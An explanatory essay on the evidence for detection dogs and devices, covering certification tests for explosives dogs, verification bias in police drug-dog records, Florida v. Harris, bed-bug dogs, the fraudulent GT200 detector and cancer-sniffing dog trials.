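Many teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on their second attempt. Luck would produce many of these passes, although practice may also help. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that it can easily remedy some of the deficits. Suppose every team has a 72% chance of passing each attempt. Then 72% of the teams that fail will pass on their second attempt without having improved, and 92% of all teams will pass within two attempts. A certificate that allows a second attempt is therefore considerably easier to earn than one would expect from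 its pass mark.

Other kinds of dog have done much worse in double-blind trials. *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* tested 70 teams whose dogs follow the scent of a particular person. In 72 searches with a single trail, the dogs set off in the right direction in 28% and made a correct find in 15%. These figures don't show how much difference the blinding made, since following a person outdoors is a different task from searching a car, and probably a harder one.

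### Explosives dogs and Standard 092

Karpinsky and colleagues asked whether working explosives dogs could meet ANSI/ASB Standard 092, the demanding American standard for training and certifying them. The standard came from a committee of experts under OSAC, which NIST set up in 2014 to improve forensic standards. Nobody had checked whether teams that met it also performed well at work.

The researchers tested 56 teams from police forces, government and private companies, over two days each at an office building in the Southwest, a university in the Southeast and a prison in the West. For the certification part, teams searched rooms, vehicles, parcels and baggage, and completed two odour recognition line-ups of 24 boxes. This part used six explosives, which the researchers do not name for security reasons. Teams also completed more realistic scenarios, such as checking people with bags, a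 heap of boxes or a large outdoor area. All the searches were single-blind.

None of the 54 teams that took part for at least a full day reached the pass mark of 90% correct alerts with under 10% false alerts. The best team had 88% correct alerts and 6% false alerts. Seven others detected more than 70% of the targets, but 21 teams detected between 36% and 50%, and 15 detected less than 35%. Hints from the evaluators would probably have raised these scores, so such hints are unlikely to explain the poor results.

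Teams in the Southeast detected significantly more targets than those at the other two sites, but they also had the most false alerts, at 13% in the certification searches and 15% in the scenarios, compared with 6% and 7% in the Southwest. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the Southeastern teams were more willing to call an alert, which raises the rates of both correct and false alerts even if the dogs are no better at telling explosives from other things. The Western teams seemed to have more trouble telling them apart, because their correct and false alert rates were closer together.

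Many of the failures probably occurred because the dogs had trained too little on some of the explosives. Four of the six are expensive or hard to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when they take a certification test. At the Southwestern site, detection of Explosive 4 rose from 28% on the first day to 74% on the second. The certification searches presented it in a parcel and a line-up on both days, so a change of hiding place doesn't explain the improvement. Other changes between days are harder to interpret. In the West, detection of Explosive 2 fell from 92% to 35%, but the evaluators had moved it from a room to a parcel.

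Lauryn DeGreeff, who worked on the study, told FIU News in *New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources* that the standards were not too high and that handlers needed better support. The interviews by Sucher and colleagues partly support this. Private contractors said they could not get the explosives used in the test, and one police handler had been able to run his dog no more than ten times because his unit was short of staff. Of the explosives-dog handlers in the accompanying survey, 74% had a national certificate for their dog, but only 14% had certified it under Standard 092 and 44% had never heard of the standard. The researchers surveyed volunteers, many of them reached through social media, so handlers in general may know even less about it.

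### Alerts to marker pens and anti-static bags

In the Karpinsky trials, the dogs alerted falsely to distractors more often than to blanks, and most often to Sharpie marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers store explosives in anti-static bags and label the containers with Sharpies. A dog may therefore smell ink or plastic whenever it earns a reward, and learn to look for those smells as well as the explosive, or instead of it.

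The researchers had also packed the test explosives in anti-static bags, so a dog that had learned to find the bags would have scored some correct alerts for the wrong reason. An empty bag in the same kind of container can reveal this, because a dog responding to the explosive should ignore it.

Among the blanks, the dogs alerted most often to an empty TADD, a small device that holds a training sample and releases its odour. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that some dogs associate the device with rewards. One handler gave Sucher and colleagues the opposite explanation, that her dog had never encountered a TADD and alerted to anything unfamiliar. Each explanation could be true of some dogs, and a trainer could find out which applies by letting each dog get used to empty devices without a reward and then testing it again.

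### Whether the standard predicts work in the field

Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that meeting Standard 092 may predict success in real operations, because teams that did well in the certification searches tended to do well in the scenarios too. The eight best teams detected an average of 79% of targets in the certification searches and 86% in the scenarios, and the weakest teams generally did badly in both. But two teams that detected between 36% and 50% of targets in the certification searches scored 100% and 80% in the scenarios, and the Western teams as a group did significantly worse in the scenarios. The scenarios also contained only a handful of targets, so a perfect score required fewer correct alerts.

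The scenarios were more realistic than the certification searches, but they were still tests. The researchers ran them on the same days and at the same sites as the certification searches, used the same explosives, and knew where everything was. An unwell dog or an evaluator who gave hints could have affected both scores and made them agree. Because no team passed, the study can't show whether teams that meet the standard do better than teams that don't. It supports the modest claim that a team's results in one staged search are a guide to its results in another, but it provides no evidence that 90% is the right pass mark.

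Small changes in presentation made a large difference to detection rates, though both versions of the test were meant to follow the same standard. In the Southwest, where the researchers taped the parcels shut, 5% of 20 teams found Explosive 4 on the first day and 67% of the 12 teams that searched on the second day did. In the Southeast, where the boxes were folded shut without tape, the rates were 70% and 100%.

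Bunker and colleagues followed this up with 13 teams in Texas and Florida, all certified to detect explosives. Each team searched ten taped boxes, one containing C4 and one containing TNT. Together they found 7 of the 26 targets, or 27%. The researchers then put the explosives in ammunition boxes with holes drilled in the top, which let out more odour. All 13 teams detected the C4, but only two detected the TNT. The tape could explain why teams had missed the C4, but 11 certified teams failed to recognise TNT even when it was much easier to smell.

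Each dog then had less than half an hour of training, first on TNT and then on parcels with progressively smaller holes, and was rewarded for sniffing where odour could escape. In a second test with ten taped boxes, the teams found 16 of 26 targets, or 62%. Eight teams improved and none got worse, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0078). But there was no control group, and false alerts also increased. The second test had the same layout as the first, so handlers may have expected two targets and become more willing to call an alert, which would increase both hits and false alerts. A double-blind retest with a random number of targets would have shown whether the dogs themselves had improved.

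### How many blank trials a certificate needs

A team that makes no false alerts in its test may still have a high false-alert rate, because a short test gives it few chances to make one. Suppose that a team alerts falsely in a proportion *p* of blank trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* blank trials without a false alert is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

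(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the false-alert rate.

| Blank trials, all without a false alert | Approximate bound (3/*n*) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No use for so few | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
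| 300 | 1% | 1% |

A team needs about 30 blank trials with no mistakes, or 46 with one mistake, to show that its false-alert rate is below 10%, as Standard 092 requires. Many certifications allow a mistake without requiring more trials. The Washington State police training commission's *Scoresheet Packet Narcotic Detection Canine Team* (WSCJTC, 2024) deducts ten points for a first false response and fails the team for a second. Under a rule like that, a team that alerts falsely in 10% of blank trials has a 74% chance of getting through ten blank trials, but only an 18% chance of getting through 30.

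The upper bound on a team's false-alert rate also depends on what counts as a trial. A team that completed all the certification searches in the Karpinsky study, excluding the line-ups, encountered 65 distractors and blanks. If it gave no false alerts on those, the upper bound would be just under 5% per object. But only three of the searches had no target anywhere, and giving no false alerts in three searches is compatible with false alerts in as many as 63% of empty areas. In DeChant's experiment, 40% of professional teams called a false alert in an empty area. A team that did so in 40% of empty areas would search three in a row without a false alert about one time in five.

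Empty areas matter more in testing bomb dogs, because the places they search rarely contain a bomb. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching some 500 cars and finding nothing. Even a 1% false-alert rate would produce about five false alerts in a search that size, and a team would need 300 trials without a false alert to show that its rate was no higher. Multiple objects in one room are a poor substitute for separate searches, because the handler's mood or suspicion can affect every call in the room, so the trials are not independent.

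The same arithmetic applies to missed targets. A team that finds all five hides in a test could still be missing up to 45% of them in the long run. Good teams can also fail short tests by chance. The Karpinsky certification searches contained 22 targets over both days, including the line-ups, so a 90% pass mark allowed two misses. A team that detects exactly 90% of targets in the long run would miss three or more and fail 38% of the time.

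Few agencies could fit 300 blank searches into a certification test. The searches would take 15 hours at the three minutes per room that Karpinsky and colleagues allowed, which is nearly all of the 16 hours of maintenance training that OSAC's standards recommend each month. An agency could instead spread them over a year of ordinary training, at about six a week. The rooms would have to vary, targets would have to turn up often enough that handlers couldn't assume a room was empty, and someone would have to write down each call before learning the answer. Pooling results from many teams would be quicker, but it would give only an average, so one unreliable team could go unnoticed among twenty good ones.

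## Records of detectors in use

Certification tests last a few days, but a working detector produces alerts all year. Police forces log thousands of searches, and the advantage of these logs over staged tests is that the targets and hiding places are real. Their weakness is that officers check what is there after an alert but almost never when the detector gives no alert.

### What a log leaves out

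Suppose a drug dog sniffs 1,000 cars and alerts to 50. Officers search those 50 and find drugs in 20, so the predictive value is 20/50, or 40%. They let the other 950 go unsearched, so the same log could come from a town where few of those cars carry drugs or one where many do.

| | Few drugs missed | Many drugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50 | 50 |
| Hits | 20 | 20 |
| Misses (not in the log) | 5 | 180 |
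| Predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 20/25 = 80% | 20/200 = 10% |
| Share of all cars with drugs | 2.5% | 20% |

In the first town, the dog finds most of the drugs, and a car it alerts to is 16 times as likely as the average car to contain them. In the second, it misses nine in ten cars carrying drugs, and a car it alerts to is only twice as likely as average to contain them. Calculating sensitivity from the searched cars alone would give 100% in both towns, because the dog alerted to every car known to contain drugs. This error, called verification bias, arises whenever the detector's result determines which cases get checked.

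The remedy is to search a random sample of the 950 cars the dog did not alert to. If officers searched 95 of them, they would expect to find drugs in about 18 in the second town and probably in none or one in the first. If they found none, then by the arithmetic used earlier for blank trials, at most about 3% of the 950, or some 30 cars, contain drugs. The dog's sensitivity would then be at least 20/50, or 40%. A customs service that is allowed to open any parcel could run this kind of check. Police generally can't search people the dog has passed without alerting, because the law requires a reason for a search.

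### Drug dogs in New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales has unusually good public data on drug dogs, because its 2001 law on their use required an independent review. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covers two years in which 17 dogs screened people at stations, pubs, streets and dance parties. The dogs alerted 10,211 times, and police found drugs after 2,664 of those alerts (26%). Nobody recorded how many people the dogs had sniffed, so neither sensitivity nor specificity can be calculated.

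It is also hard to say how much better than chance 26% is, because no one measured the share of passers-by who had drugs on them at the time. A chemist who made a submission to the review thought the dogs were doing little better than guessing, because a survey had found that 35.5% of Australians in their twenties had used illegal drugs in the past year. But someone who used drugs in the past year is probably not carrying any on a given day, so the share carrying them is surely much lower. A police commander made the opposite mistake when he called the result impressive compared with random breath tests, of which about 3% are positive. Random tests are expected to have a low yield because nothing has singled out the drivers.

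The find rate for individual dogs ranged from 7% to 56%. Some dogs were probably worse than others, but they also worked in different places. Police found drugs after 47% of alerts in the district that hosted a large music festival and after 15% in suburban Burwood. A mediocre dog at a festival could therefore have a better record than a good dog at a commuter station. To compare the dogs fairly, police would have had to rotate them through the same places.

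The overall rate has hardly changed since. According to InDaily's *‘Obscene’ number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023), police made more than 94,000 searches after dog alerts between 2013 and June 2023 and found nothing in nearly 71,000, a find rate of about 25%.

More recent figures cover only strip searches. Redfern Legal Centre (2025) gives the figures for 2014 to 2023, and a minister's written answer, NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), gives those for 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the searches that followed an alert from the totals leaves the searches without an alert as a comparison group.

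| Period | Strip searches after a dog alert | Drugs found | Other strip searches | Drugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 6,716 | 40% | 75,755 | 11% |
| 2024 | 355 | 61% | 1,840 | 37% |
| 2025 | 213 | 62% | 1,776 | 33% |

The most likely explanation for the rise from 40% to 62% is that officers now strip-search fewer people and choose them more carefully, which would raise the find rate even if the dogs had not improved. In searches without an alert, the find rate tripled over the same period, while the number of searches fell from about 7,600 a year to 1,800. In every period, police found drugs more often after an alert than without one. This is some evidence that alerts carry information, though dogs also tend to work at festivals and stations where more people may be carrying drugs.

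### The residual-odour defence

InDaily describes the searches that found nothing as incorrect detections. Handlers argue that the dog was right in these cases, because it detects a smell, and the smell of a drug can stay on clothes or a car seat after the drug has gone.

The New South Wales police used this argument to claim an accuracy of 70%. They counted the 2,664 searches that found drugs as successes, along with 4,456 that found nothing but in which the person admitted some contact with drugs. The state's police union counted every outcome except a denial as a success, which gave about 80%. It added that people who deny contact may be lying, and that handlers therefore put the true figure well over 90%.

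The admissions are poor evidence that the dogs were detecting residual odour, although some of these alerts were probably responses to it. The NSW Ombudsman found that some admissions referred to drug use weeks, months or more than a year earlier. About a fifth came from people who said only that they had been, or might have been, near others who were smoking, although the police said they knew of no scientific evidence that dogs alert to such people. Officers often suggested the explanation. One officer asked a man whether anyone had smoked around him and, when he said yes, told him that was probably the reason. Most importantly, no one asked the people the dogs had ignored. If 60% of them would also have admitted some contact with drugs, the admissions are no evidence that the dogs had detected anything.

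A police search log cannot settle whether a drug dog is reliable, because it cannot prove that any alert was false. If police find drugs, the dog was right. If they find none, the dog may still have been right, since dogs sometimes alert to residue and officers sometimes miss drugs. One handler, for example, found ten grams of a drug inside a bread roll that his colleagues had already checked.

The defence also changes what the dog is claimed to detect. A dog that alerts to smoke from the night before may be excellent at detecting odour but poor at identifying people who are carrying drugs, and only the second ability justifies a drug search. The Ombudsman concluded that an alert alone was not enough for reasonable suspicion. Queensland's government responded to the high rate of fruitless searches by not training the dogs it uses to screen people to detect cannabis.

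Several experiments could test the defence that residue explains the empty searches. The most direct would use a line-up of volunteers, some carrying cannabis, some wearing clothes exposed to smoke an hour, a day or a week earlier, and some clean, with nobody present knowing who was who. The results would show how long residue keeps triggering alerts. In the street, researchers could swab the clothes of people the dog had alerted to and of people it had passed, and send both sets to a laboratory that didn't know which was which. If the defence is right, swabs from the people the dog had alerted to should contain traces much more often.

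Training could also reduce the problem, but practice in New South Wales may have made it worse. The police said that handlers fed a dog only once drugs had been confirmed. The Ombudsman's observers saw handlers feed their dogs after most alerts, whether or not the search had found anything. A dog rewarded this way has no reason to distinguish a person carrying cannabis from one whose jacket smells of it.

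### Florida v. Harris

The US Supreme Court considered how much such records matter in *Florida v. Harris* (2013, full text on FindLaw). In 2006 a Florida officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and Wheetley's dog, Aldo, alerted at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but found ingredients for making methamphetamine, including 200 pseudoephedrine pills and 8,000 matches. Wheetley stopped Harris again while Harris was on bail. Aldo alerted at the same door, and the search turned up nothing of interest.

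Florida's highest court ruled that training and certification were not enough to show that Aldo, a drug-detection dog, was reliable. The state also had to produce his field records, including alerts after which no drugs were found. His handler, Wheetley, had no record of those because he logged only alerts that led to arrests. That log can't be used to calculate even the predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct.

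The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can mislead in both directions. If a dog fails to alert to drugs in a car, the officer usually doesn't search, so the miss goes unnoticed. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been too well hidden, or the dog may have smelled a residue. In a controlled test, the designers know where the drugs are. The Court therefore held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog in a controlled setting, or the dog has recently completed a training programme that tested it, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search. Defendants can still challenge the standards of the test, argue that the officer cued the dog, or ask about its history in the field.

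Kagan's account of what field records leave out is correct, and the first half of it is verification bias. But her argument depends on the quality of the controlled test, and the evidence about Aldo was weak. His only certificate had expired, and he had earned it while working with a different handler. Wheetley hid the drugs himself in the weekly exercises, so they weren't even single-blind. Harris's lawyers didn't raise the lack of blind testing until the case reached the Supreme Court, which refused to consider the argument because they had not made it at trial.

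A second difficulty is that whether an alert justifies a search depends on how likely the search is to find something, and a certification test cannot measure this. That likelihood, the alert's predictive value, depends on how many of the cars contain drugs, which the examiner decides in a test. A complete field log can be used to estimate it at least approximately, although the log is a poor measure of how well the dog detects odours. The Court wrote that a well-trained dog's alert makes it fairly probable that police will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime, even allowing for residual odour. This is a factual claim about traffic stops, and the records the Court played down are the most direct way to check it.

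### Bed-bug dogs in real apartments

Pest-control companies hire out dogs that smell bed bugs. Researchers can check the apartments where these dogs don't alert, because they can search without a warrant if the tenant agrees. Cooper, Wang and Singh (2014), in *Accuracy of Trained Canines for Detecting Bed Bugs*, tested 11 commercial teams in New Jersey apartment buildings. To establish ground truth, they put an average of 28 traps in each preselected apartment, usually for two weeks, and searched by eye if the traps stayed empty. In the first experiment, the housing authority ordered the inspection, so the companies did not know they were being tested.

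All the companies claimed or implied an accuracy of at least 95%. An experiment reported in *Ability of Bed Bug-Detecting Canines to Locate Live Bed Bugs* (Pfiester, Koehler and Pereira, 2008) seemed to support them, with dogs 98% accurate at locating live bugs hidden in hotel rooms. In the New Jersey apartments, however, the teams detected an average of 44% of infestations and gave false alerts in 15% of clean apartments. Detection rates for single inspections ranged from 10% to 100%. Teams that found more infestations also tended to give more false alerts, so part of the difference between teams probably came from how readily they called an alert.

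One team inspected 102 apartments in one day. It found two of nine bed bug infestations and gave seven false alerts, yet 86% of its verdicts were correct. Declaring every apartment clean would have scored 91%. An ordinary customer would never have learned of the seven missed infestations, or would have assumed the bugs arrived after the inspection. The researchers may have missed some infestations too, because in this building they rechecked apartments where the team gave no alert only if those apartments had had bed bugs in the previous two years.

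The bed-bug studies also tested something like the residual-odour defence. Pfiester and colleagues gave their dogs dead bugs, cast skins and droppings as well as live bugs, and the dogs alerted to droppings only 3% of the time. In the first New Jersey experiment, at least one team gave a false alert in 50% of the clean apartments that had once been infested and in 56% of those with no known history of bugs. If old traces had caused the false alerts, the rate would have been higher in the previously infested apartments. The dogs were also not simply detecting bugs before the traps did, because when Cooper and colleagues followed up the apartments with false alerts over the next year, bugs turned up in only one.

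To find out why dogs that did well in tests did badly in apartments, researchers tested a team that had found 15% of natural infestations on hidden sachets of live bugs. The team found 10 of 12. It also alerted to 4 of 12 empty sachets, one in the third apartment and all three in the fourth, so the dog may have begun to look for the sachet or the smell of the gloves used to place it. Every company reported at least 95% accuracy in its own training, but none trained on natural infestations. Cues like these can inflate training records, which is a problem for any court that presumes a dog is reliable because of its training.

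Handlers caused some of the misses. On one team's second day, the dog alerted at the right spot in all four infested apartments, but the handler dismissed three of the alerts because he thought the dog was trying to get a reward. Summer heat may also have tired some of the dogs in the first two experiments, and most of the handlers had far less training than police handlers. The 44% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to drug or explosives dogs. The gap between planted and natural targets could well exist for them too, but hardly anyone can measure it.

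### The ADE 651 and the GT200

A log of successes can make a detector look useful even if it detects nothing. The ADE 651 and the GT200, both sold by British companies, were handles with a swinging antenna that was supposed to point towards explosives or drugs. The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors* reports that Thailand's science agency later found that the GT200 was two pieces of plastic with no electronic circuits. The antenna swung when the user's hand tilted slightly, as a dowsing rod does, so it tended to point wherever the user expected something to be.

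Iraqi forces used the ADE 651 at checkpoints. Thailand bought 535 GT200s at $27,000 or more each, according to Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010), and used many of them against an insurgency in its southern provinces. Soldiers there credited the device with finding explosives on many occasions, but they were searching places and people they already suspected, so some searches would have succeeded without it. When the antenna pointed at someone who had no explosives, the soldiers could say that it had picked up traces on the body. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010) cites lawyers in the region who said that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 were arrested because of a GT200 reading. Such an arrest could easily look like a success for the device even if the person was innocent.

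If the GT200 missed a bomb, soldiers usually found out only when the bomb exploded. Thai PBS World's *GT200* recounts that in late 2009 a search with the device missed a bomb in a car. The explosion left one person dead and dozens hurt, and another attack followed two weeks later. Isranews' *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?* reports that security forces explained one attack by saying the bombers had left with their rigged motorcycle and brought it back after the search. The head of the justice ministry's forensic institute defended the device as "better than nothing". That would be true of a weak detector used alongside others, but a useless one is worse than nothing if soldiers relax when it detects nothing.

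On 14 February 2010 Thailand's science ministry ran a blind test. In each of 20 trials, testers hid an explosive in one of four boxes and an operator used the GT200 to choose a box.

| | Correct out of 20 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GT200 | 4 | 20% |
| Expected from guessing | 5 | 25% |

Human Rights Watch called this result, four correct in 20 trials, worse than a roll of the dice, but the difference could easily be chance, since someone guessing at random would score four or fewer about 41% of the time. The test was still long enough to rule out a good detector. A device that picked the right box even 40% of the time would score this badly in only about one test in twenty. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports a similar result from a double-blind test in Mexico, where certified operators failed in 17 of 20 attempts to find a large quantity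 of amphetamine pills.

The prime minister stopped further purchases, but the armed forces said they would keep using the devices. A defence minister later argued that the opinions of the men who used the GT200 in the field should count alongside the ministry's tests. Those men had seen many alerts and very few confirmed errors, so their confidence, though sincere, was almost worthless as evidence. Iraqi forces also kept the ADE 651 for years after it was exposed. View from LL2's *R v McCormick* quotes a US inspector general's report from October 2010, which said that many lives had been lost because the wands did not work. In 2021 and 2022 the Thai army paid 10,000 baht apiece (The Nation, *NSTDA explains its THB7.57m test fee for bogus GT-200 bomb detectors*, 2022) for tests of 757 GT200s to confirm that they were useless.

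### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, an American company, sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. Unlike the GT200, the scanners do respond to metal objects, so the dispute is about how well they work. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making unsupported claims, including that the scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a school in October 2022 and stabbed another student. When the school raised the sensitivity setting to catch more knives, the false alarm rate reached 50%.

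Evolv settled with the regulator under an agreement that barred it from making unsupported claims about its scanners' accuracy and let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said the case concerned its past marketing, not the value of its product. The regulator had compared Evolv's advertising with the evidence behind it but had not measured the scanners' sensitivity itself.

A trial of weapon scanners in the New York subway in the summer of 2024 could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed. Police reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. About 9% of the alarms were correct if every knife counts as a weapon, but the police would not say how many of the knives were illegal. They may have found no guns because nobody carried one through the scanners or because the scanners missed them. To find out, the police would have had to search some of the passengers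 who set off no alarm, or send officers through with hidden guns.

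## Blind trials of dogs that smell disease

Police logs leave out a dog's misses because nobody searches the cars it doesn't alert to. Trials of medical detection dogs avoid this problem because every participant gets a diagnosis whether or not the dog alerts. Researchers can hide the diagnoses from everyone in the room and count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. But breath and urine are complex mixtures of chemicals, and nobody knows which chemicals a dog is responding to.

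Researchers can be more confident about what a dog is smelling when they make the samples themselves. In *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection*, two dogs searched for isoamyl acetate, which smells of bananas, in artificial urine. The targets and controls differed only in the added chemical, so a dog that chose correctly in a double-blind trial had almost certainly smelled it. Urine from a man with prostate cancer differs from a healthy man's in many ways unrelated to the cancer, and a dog may learn any difference that reliably earns it a reward.

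### How samples give away the answer

Even in a double-blind trial, the samples can contain spurious cues, such as the smell of the place where they were collected. Some early COVID-19 studies took infected samples from hospital patients and uninfected ones from people elsewhere, so a dog could have succeeded by recognising the smell of a hospital. Dogs might also respond to illness in general. *Can the detection dog alert on COVID-19 positive persons by sniffing axillary sweat samples?* compared sweat from 95 infected people who had symptoms with sweat from 82 uninfected people who had none. The six dogs chose correctly in 76% to 100% of trials, but they may have been detecting fever or medication.

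Samples from sick and healthy people are sometimes different substances. Vesga, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Highly sensitive scent-detection of COVID-19 patients in vivo by trained dogs*, collected saliva, sputum, nasal swabs and fluid from the windpipe from 12 infected hospital patients, but only saliva from 100 healthy volunteers. A dog could classify many of these samples correctly by telling phlegm from saliva.

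The same team diluted infected saliva to a calculated concentration of a few trillionths of a copy of the virus's genetic material per millilitre, and reported that four dogs could still find it. At that dilution, a flask would almost certainly contain no virus. The other flasks held plain salt water, so the dogs may have detected traces of something else in the saliva, or a difference in how the flasks were prepared.

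Dogs can also pick out positive samples by smelling differences in containers or storage. In the Helsinki airport study of COVID-19 dogs, the trainers kept one set of cans for infected samples and another for uninfected ones. This prevents contamination, but any smell that survives washing then marks a can as infected. Storage time becomes a cue if researchers keep scarce positive samples for months and collect fresh controls as needed. Hegazi, Monari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Olfactory Science and Technology in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that electronic noses, which combine chemical sensors with software, can likewise learn differences in storage or processing instead of the disease.

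A detector can also learn to recognise individual donors if their samples appear in both training and testing. Hegazi and colleagues describe a study in which an electronic nose detected 91% of prostate cancers. The study had turned urine from only 40 men into 800 data files. If one man's files were in both the training and test sets, the software could have scored well by recognising him.

Sick and healthy people also differ in age, diet, smoking and medication. Lazarowski and colleagues recommend controls of the same age and sex, including people with other diseases of the same organ. These controls are harder to recruit than healthy volunteers, and they usually make the test harder for the dog.

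### Prostate cancer and memorised donors

Elliker and colleagues controlled for most of these leaks, and their trial shows how convincing a dog can look before a proper test. The same team collected all the urine at one hospital, in the same way. Seven of the ten dogs were too excitable or too poorly motivated to continue. The other three were trained to pick a cancer sample out of a row of controls, and two learned to do it. The handlers did not know which sample was from a cancer patient, and an investigator out of sight told them after each choice whether it was right.

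The better dog, a nine-year-old Labrador, was right in 80% of its last 30 training runs, which convinced the team that it could smell prostate cancer. The team then ran three double-blind tests with urine from men whose samples the dogs had never smelled.

| | Last 30 training runs before the first test | Double-blind tests on new donors |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 80% | 2 of 15, then 2 of 16 |
| Border collie | 50% | 4 of 16 |
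| Expected from guessing | About 25% | 25% |

Elliker and colleagues concluded that the dogs had probably memorised individual men's urine. New donors arrived in batches of five to ten, so the same men's samples came up repeatedly in training. The Labrador's last 30 runs used urine from only 12 men with cancer, and earlier research had found that dogs could remember at least ten odours. The team had expected the full collection, from 50 men with cancer and 67 without, to be too large to memorise.

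They also considered whether the Labrador had failed because of how it was rewarded. In the first test, the handler rewarded every choice, so the dog might have stopped looking for cancer. For the second test, eight months later, a referee listened by speakerphone and told the handler immediately whether each choice was right. The Labrador did no better, so the rewards were probably not the reason it failed.

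This explanation fits poorly with one result from training, when the Labrador picked the right sample in six of eight runs with new donors (p = 0.034), whose samples it could not have memorised. But there were only 11 new controls for the eight runs, too few to fill every row without repeats. The researchers must have reused some controls or added familiar ones, and the dog could have learned to rule those out. With only eight runs, the result could also be luck.

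The dogs' failure in Elliker's trial does not show that dogs can't smell prostate cancer. In their review, Hegazi and colleagues attribute the failure to repeated exposure to the same samples. They cite one study with sensitivity and specificity of about 91%, and another, led by Taverna, with more than 900 participants, sensitivity above 98% and specificity above 96%. Taverna is also an author of the review, and the training controls in his study were healthy young people at first and later included women. A dog can reject such controls by their age or sex, so high specificity means little if the test included many of them.

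Dogs face a harder test when the controls are men whose doctors suspected cancer but whose biopsies found none. *Feasibility of integrating canine olfaction with chemical and microbial profiling of urine* used such controls in a double-blind pilot. Two experienced dogs each detected five of seven aggressive cancers, with specificities of 76% and 70%. Seven cancers are too few to estimate sensitivity well, since five out of seven is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 96%. The low specificity is more informative, because doctors would want the test to rule out cancer in men like these controls.

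### Software that reads dogs

The breath study by Half and colleagues was much larger and used separate samples for training and testing, so memorised samples can't explain its results. Each participant breathed into a surgical mask for five minutes. Labradors trained to sit beside a cancer sample then sniffed the masks in sets of six, with none, one or two from people with cancer. Cameras and sensors recorded the dogs, and software did the job of a handler, classifying each sample from the dog's sitting, sniffing and body language. Four dogs sniffed each set and the majority decided, with a fifth dog to break ties.

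Half and colleagues compared the system's results for the four cancers the dogs had trained on (93.9% sensitivity, 94.3% specificity) with how a single dog would have done if only its sitting counted. The single dog's specificity was similar, at 93.9%, but its sensitivity was only 64.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to the AI.

However, this comparison changes two things at once, because the full system has the software and also uses at least four dogs. Extra dogs could account for much of the gain. Suppose that five dogs each had the single dog's accuracy and made their mistakes independently, and that any two sits counted as an alert. The chance of detecting a cancer would then be one minus the chance that no dog or only one dog sat:

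1 − 0.356^5 − 5 × 0.644 × 0.356^4 = 94%

The same calculation gives a specificity of 97%, so in theory five dogs could match the system without any AI. In practice, the dogs probably find the same samples difficult, which would make the gain smaller. A fair test of the software would compare it with a simple count of the same dogs' sits.

After the trial, the team built a second algorithm that also used participants' age, other personal details and medical history. It reached 94.8% sensitivity and 96.2% specificity on data not used to train it. But the participants with cancer were considerably older than the others, so age would help identify them, and the small improvement may not come from any signal in their breath.

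### Whether the dogs were smelling cancer

The median age was 54 among people without cancer, and between 60 and 70 among patients with each of the four cancers the dogs were trained to detect. About 9% of the people without cancer smoked, compared with 25% of the lung cancer patients. Half and colleagues tried to limit cues other than the cancer itself. Participants could not give a sample within two hours of smoking, or within an hour of eating or drinking coffee or alcohol. The researchers also excluded people treated for cancer in the previous seven years, gave samples random numbers and kept the diagnoses from the laboratory staff.

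The study's best evidence comes from comparing people of similar age and comparing smokers with other smokers. Among participants aged 65 or over, the system detected 151 of 160 cancers and gave false alerts for only 10 of 135 people without cancer. A detector that responded to age would have given many more false alerts in this group. Among smokers, the system detected 39 of 44 cancers and gave 7 false alerts in 97 people. Neither age nor smoking can therefore explain most of the result.

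The place of recruitment is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Some participants were being screened at a cancer prevention centre, and others were having a biopsy for a suspected tumour. If most of the people with cancer came from biopsy clinics and most of the others from the screening centre, the dogs could have learned the smell of a clinic, medication or stress. The article breaks down the results by age, sex and smoking, but not by clinic or reason for attending. Comparing people with and without cancer within the biopsy group would test this explanation.

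Excluding people with benign tumours weakens that check. They are close to ideal controls because they have gone through the same clinic with the same worries and have a real growth, but no cancer. If the dogs had passed over them, that would have been strong evidence that the dogs could smell malignancy. If the dogs had alerted, the cue might have been the clinic or any abnormal growth.

The system also detected 63 of 77 cancers (81.8%) of types the dogs had never trained on, including kidney, thyroid and ovarian tumours. Half and colleagues plausibly suggest that different cancers share part of their odour, but the dogs would also alert to untrained cancers if they had learned to recognise a biopsy clinic or signs of serious illness. The drop from 93.9% to 81.8% is unlikely to be due to chance and is some evidence that the dogs had learned something specific to the trained cancers. If a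 clinic's smell were the only cue, the rates should have been about the same, unless the patients with untrained cancers went to different clinics.

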